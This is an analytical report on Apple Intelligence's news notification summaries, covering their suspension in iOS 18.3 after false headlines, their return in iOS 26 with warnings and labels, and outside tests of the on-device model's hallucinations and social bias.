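The category was a crude way to decide which apps to exclude. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* points out that it covered the BBC, CNN and the New York Times, but also Disney+, Apple Music and GarageBand, Apple's app for making music. iClarified's *iOS 18.3 Beta 3 Disables Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for Select Apps* (2025) found the notice "Temporarily Unavailable" beside YouTube and Apple's own News app but not beside X, where many news organisations post their headlines. Pixel Envy wrote in *Changes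 to Notification Summaries in New iOS 18.3 Beta* that it could not recall Apple ever using an App Store category to change how the system behaves. The blog also regretted that Apple had not put its own logo next to the summaries. A logo would have identified Apple as the author, whereas readers have to learn what italics mean.

MacRumors (2025) reported the public release of iOS 18.3 on 27 January. Apple suspended the news summaries through this update, so phones with iOS 18.2 presumably kept summarising news until their owners installed it. MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025) had published the release notes six days before the release. In them, Apple described the news summaries as "temporarily unavailable" and promised that users who opted in would see them again.

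### "Zero risk"

The BBC said it was pleased that Apple had listened and looked forward to working with the company "constructively on next steps". It had asked Apple to fix the feature, but Apple suspended it instead. The BBC set no public conditions for the feature's return.

RSF's Berthier said that Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk it will publish inaccurate headlines". In the same BBC News article, Jonathan Bright, the head of AI for public services at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said that firms had no way of "systematically guaranteeing that AI models will never hallucinate, apart from human oversight". If Bright was right, no automatic summary could meet RSF's condition, which amounted to a permanent ban. Even human oversight would not eliminate the risk, because editors also make mistakes.

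A more practical standard would be that summaries should be wrong no more often than the publishers' own alerts. Applying it would require the error rates of both, and Apple had not disclosed the rate for its summaries. That rate would have to be very low in any case. If one summary in a thousand were false, a million people who each got one news summary a day would see a total of a thousand false headlines daily.

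There is also a good reason to be almost as strict as RSF. The acceptable risk depends on the benefit, and summarizing a news alert saves people only a few words of reading. The A.V. Club's *Apple Intelligence will stop summarizing news notifications (for now)* doubted that any improvement could make a summary better than the journalist's own headline.

The NUJ had demanded the feature's removal as firmly as RSF, but was more flexible about what should come next. Séamus Dooley, its assistant general secretary, welcomed the suspension and called for "increased scrutiny addressing inaccuracies" in any further development of the feature, according to InPublishing's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries*. He did not say who should provide this scrutiny or how accurate the summaries would have to be before Apple could restore them.

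## The return of news summaries and later tests

Apple restored the news summaries in the fourth test version of iOS 26, which developers received on 22 July 2025. The public release followed on 15 September, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Release Notes* (2025). By then, people who had installed iOS 18.3 when it came out had gone more than seven months without the summaries. Apple brought them back with a warning that false headlines were still possible, although RSF had wanted it to wait until there was no such risk.

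### The new safeguards

After the update, a set-up screen offers summaries for three groups of apps: "News & Entertainment", "Communication & Social" and "All Other Apps". Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, quoting Ars Technica, adds that the screen gives examples from the apps on the user's phone. The first group still puts newspapers with entertainment apps, as the January suspension did. But the settings have a switch for each app, as TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* explains, so someone can keep summaries for a podcast app and turn them off for the BBC.

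Anyone who selects the news group sees a warning in bright red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Miller quotes the text in *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, and AppleInsider notes that the other two groups have no such warning. The warning describes the earlier errors well. In one of AppleInsider's examples, a headline said that the comedian Nikki Glaser had "killed as host of the Golden Globes", meaning she had been very funny, but the summary said she had been killed at the ceremony. The warning is poorly timed, because users see it during set-up, perhaps months before they first receive a false headline.

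According to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*, each summary of news alerts now has the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" under it, while summaries from other kinds of app have only the italics. The added line is much clearer than the italics alone.

A prompt on a group of summarised news alerts asks whether the user wants to "continue summarising" alerts from that app, with the buttons "Turn Off" and "Continue". It appears only once, and by then the user may have seen just one summary from the app, which is not much to judge accuracy by. As before, users can report a faulty summary to Apple, but publishers cannot withdraw their alerts.

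### Opt-in or on by default?

Reports disagreed on whether users had to ask for news summaries. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* stated that they would turn on automatically with Apple Intelligence, but later said only that this "seems" to be so. It cited a note from Apple that the summaries would "automatically appear when available". That sounds like Apple's January promise to users who had already opted in, made before the new set-up screen existed. The reports that describe this screen agree that it asks users to choose.

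Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 tells users to turn summaries on, tap "Choose Notifications to Summarize", select the ones they want and confirm. Apple's iPad guide for iPadOS 18 gave the same instructions, so this doesn't prove that Apple added the selection step for news. Neither guide mentions news apps or says whether any group is already ticked when the screen opens.

The summaries are best described as opt-in, since users see a set-up screen that lists news as a separate option. If Apple selects that option in advance, though, the choice means less, because many people accept the default settings.

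### What Apple disclosed about the model

Apple explained the new warnings better than it explained any changes to the summaries. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* said the company had not been "particularly forthcoming" about what was different. Its writer, Ryan Christoffel, assumed that Apple had improved the underlying models.

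An article on Apple's machine-learning website (Apple, 2025) describes the new on-device model that replaced the 2024 version. Like its predecessor, it has about 3 billion parameters. Apple compressed most of the weights to 2 bits each, compared with an average of about 3.7 in 2024, and accounted for this compression during training. It then added adapters to recover lost quality. On two standard tests, the compressed model did about 4.6% worse in mathematics and 1.5% better in general knowledge. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the model condenses a headline.

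Human graders also compared the model's answers with those of similar models from other companies. Summarisation was one of 13 kinds of task, but Apple published only combined results. The model did better than Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen-2.5-3B in every language group and was competitive with two 4-billion-parameter models in English. Apple wrote that it also tested individual features, such as a tool that turns a photographed flyer into a calendar entry. It did not publish an accuracy figure for news summaries or update the 2024 result in which graders rated 10% of notification summaries as poor.

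Apple's April 2025 post on differential privacy has little bearing on news summaries, because the privacy problem it addresses in email hardly arises with news. BBC alerts are public and go to many phones, so Apple could collect thousands of them, summarise them and have editors check the results without using anyone's private data. Only the mix of alerts waiting on a phone is private, and Apple could imitate that by assembling its own stacks of alerts.

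### Errors after the relaunch

The first odd summaries appeared within days of the July test version. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported one that condensed five items from Apple's own News app to "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". The article is translated from German, so the on-screen wording may have been slightly different. heise online considered all three points true but hardly comprehensible. Under Apple's 2024 grading scheme, the summary would fail on composition rather than groundedness. It is also less dangerous than "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", because it looks odd enough to check.

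heise online also wrote that the BBC had asked Apple not to reactivate the summaries. That would be a stronger demand than any in the BBC's public statements in January.

Christoffel had a better experience after the public release. He could not remember any inaccurate summaries with iOS 26, whereas with iOS 18 he had noticed about one a week across all his apps. He also looked for reports of new controversies and found none, although far more people now owned a suitable phone. The lack of public complaints is stronger evidence than his memory, because journalists had shared several false headlines in the first weeks of 2025 and had good reason to look for new ones. But the set-up screen may partly explain the lack of complaints, if many people chose not to have their news summarised.

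In May 2026, Lifehacker discussed a post on the Reddit forum r/iOS and asked whether Apple Intelligence was now inventing words. The blog kltechs reposted the article as *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (2026). An invented word may be unsupported by the source text, but it is easier to spot than an invented event. The article itself invents an event when it says the 2024 summary reported that Mangione had killed himself in jail. The actual summary mentioned neither a death nor a jail.

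### Tests from outside Apple

AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, looked for social bias in the on-device model and published its results in February 2026. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) and The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* together describe four tests:

| What the test examined | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
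| Mentions of ethnicity | 200 invented news stories in four versions, each summarised ten times | The summary mentioned the ethnicity of white people in 53% of cases, Black people in 64%, Hispanic people in 86% and Asian people in 89% |
| First names | 200 real BBC headlines | The summary kept women's first names in 80% of cases and men's in 69% |
| Gender and jobs | About 70,000 texts with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either | The summary tied the pronoun to one person in 77% of cases, and 67% of these choices followed gender stereotypes |
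| Other social traits | 900 ambiguous texts on eight traits, such as disability, religion and sexual orientation | The summary invented an association in 15% of cases, and 72% of these followed stereotypes |

The Decoder and AppleInsider both give the total as more than 10,000 summaries. This is technically true but greatly understates the total, since the test on jobs alone used about 70,000 texts.

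The last two tests come closest to the errors in the news summaries. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive for something, and the source did not say which client. The model assigned the result to the client whom the text described as gay. In another, one of two panellists was unfamiliar with the topic, and the model attributed this to the panellist of short stature. Both errors resemble the summary that attributed the supermarket's position on inheritance tax to Starmer. In all three cases, the model attached a fact to the wrong person or to a person the text had not singled out, which is a hallucination in the strict sense.

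The ethnicity test found a different problem, a bias in what the model leaves out. It cuts "white" from summaries more often than "Asian". A summary that calls a man Asian when the story does so is fully supported by the story, so a grader who checked each summary for false statements would find nothing wrong. The pattern would show up only across many summaries.

AI Forensics also gave the 900 texts to Google's Gemma3-1B, a model with about a third as many parameters. Gemma invented associations in 6% of cases, and 59% of those followed stereotypes. If each text produced one summary, Apple's model invented about 135 associations and Google's about 54. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so a small model doesn't have to invent associations as often as Apple's does. The difference in the share that followed stereotypes, 72% for Apple's model and 59% for Google's, is less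 certain because 54 cases are too few to measure Google's figure precisely.

AppleInsider saw the deliberately ambiguous texts as the study's biggest flaw, and quoted AI Forensics' own admission that they were "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications". The objection is valid for the study's rates. Most real messages make clear who "she" is, so summaries should not be expected to invent who "she" is for 77% of them, or to add prejudice to 15% of news alerts. But deliberately ambiguous texts are a sensible way to test what a model does when it has to guess, and cutting a headline to a few words can create an ambiguity that the full text did not have.

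The second objection, which is more serious when applying the figures to the lock screen, is that AI Forensics did not test the notification feature. It built an app with Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives outside developers access to the on-device model that Apple says is at the core of Apple Intelligence. In 2024, however, Apple had added an adapter and its own instructions for notification summaries, and either could make the invented associations rarer or more common. The study therefore shows a tendency in the underlying model, and its results apply most directly to other companies' apps that summarise texts through the framework. The test on real BBC headlines avoids the problem of artificial texts, but it did not test the notification feature either. Its published result concerns names and does not show how many of the 200 summaries were accurate.

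AI Forensics also cited a part of the EU's AI Act that RSF had not relied on. It argued that Apple's model is large enough to count as a general-purpose model, a class with its own duties whether or not anyone uses the model for news. It added that Apple had not signed the voluntary code of practice for such models and benefited from a two-year transition period.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, have tested AI on the news more directly, but they tested chat assistants. In a BBC study of February 2025, journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. In a joint study that October, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45%. About 31% of the answers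 had serious problems with their sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The two studies' overall rates aren't directly comparable, because the second covered many more outlets and languages. Nor do the rates carry over to Apple's summaries, because an assistant has to find its sources and compose an answer, while Apple's model only has to shorten a text it is given, which should be easier.

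### The 2026 models and iOS 27

Apple announced its third generation of models on 8 June 2026, so the AI Forensics results describe an older system. Apple built the new models in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models (Apple, 2026). Two of the five run on the device. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and most of the rest stay in the phone's storage until needed. The larger model works only on Apple's more powerful devices.

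In a direct comparison on general text tasks, Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core to the 2025 model on 45.6% of prompts and the older model on 23.3%. The new model is clearly better overall, but when the graders had a preference, they chose the old one about a third of the time. The comparison also doesn't show how often either model is wrong. Apple published results for individual features such as synthetic voices and dictation, but again none for notifications or news.

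Apple has not said which of the two models writes the summaries. If it uses the larger model on phones that can run it, the same BBC alerts could be summarized better on some phones than on others.

iOS 27 was out by 18 September 2026, when Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*, reviewed what was new. Notification summaries remain part of the system. Apple includes them on a support page among the features it has supported since iOS 26, and not among the additions. The user guide still has people choose which notifications to summarise, and says nothing about a special rule for news.

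None of the additions on the support page gives the model access to the article behind an alert, which heise online had considered the only real solution. One addition merges related notifications, but only in the Home app, where several alerts from household devices can now become a single notification about one activity that updates as the activity continues.
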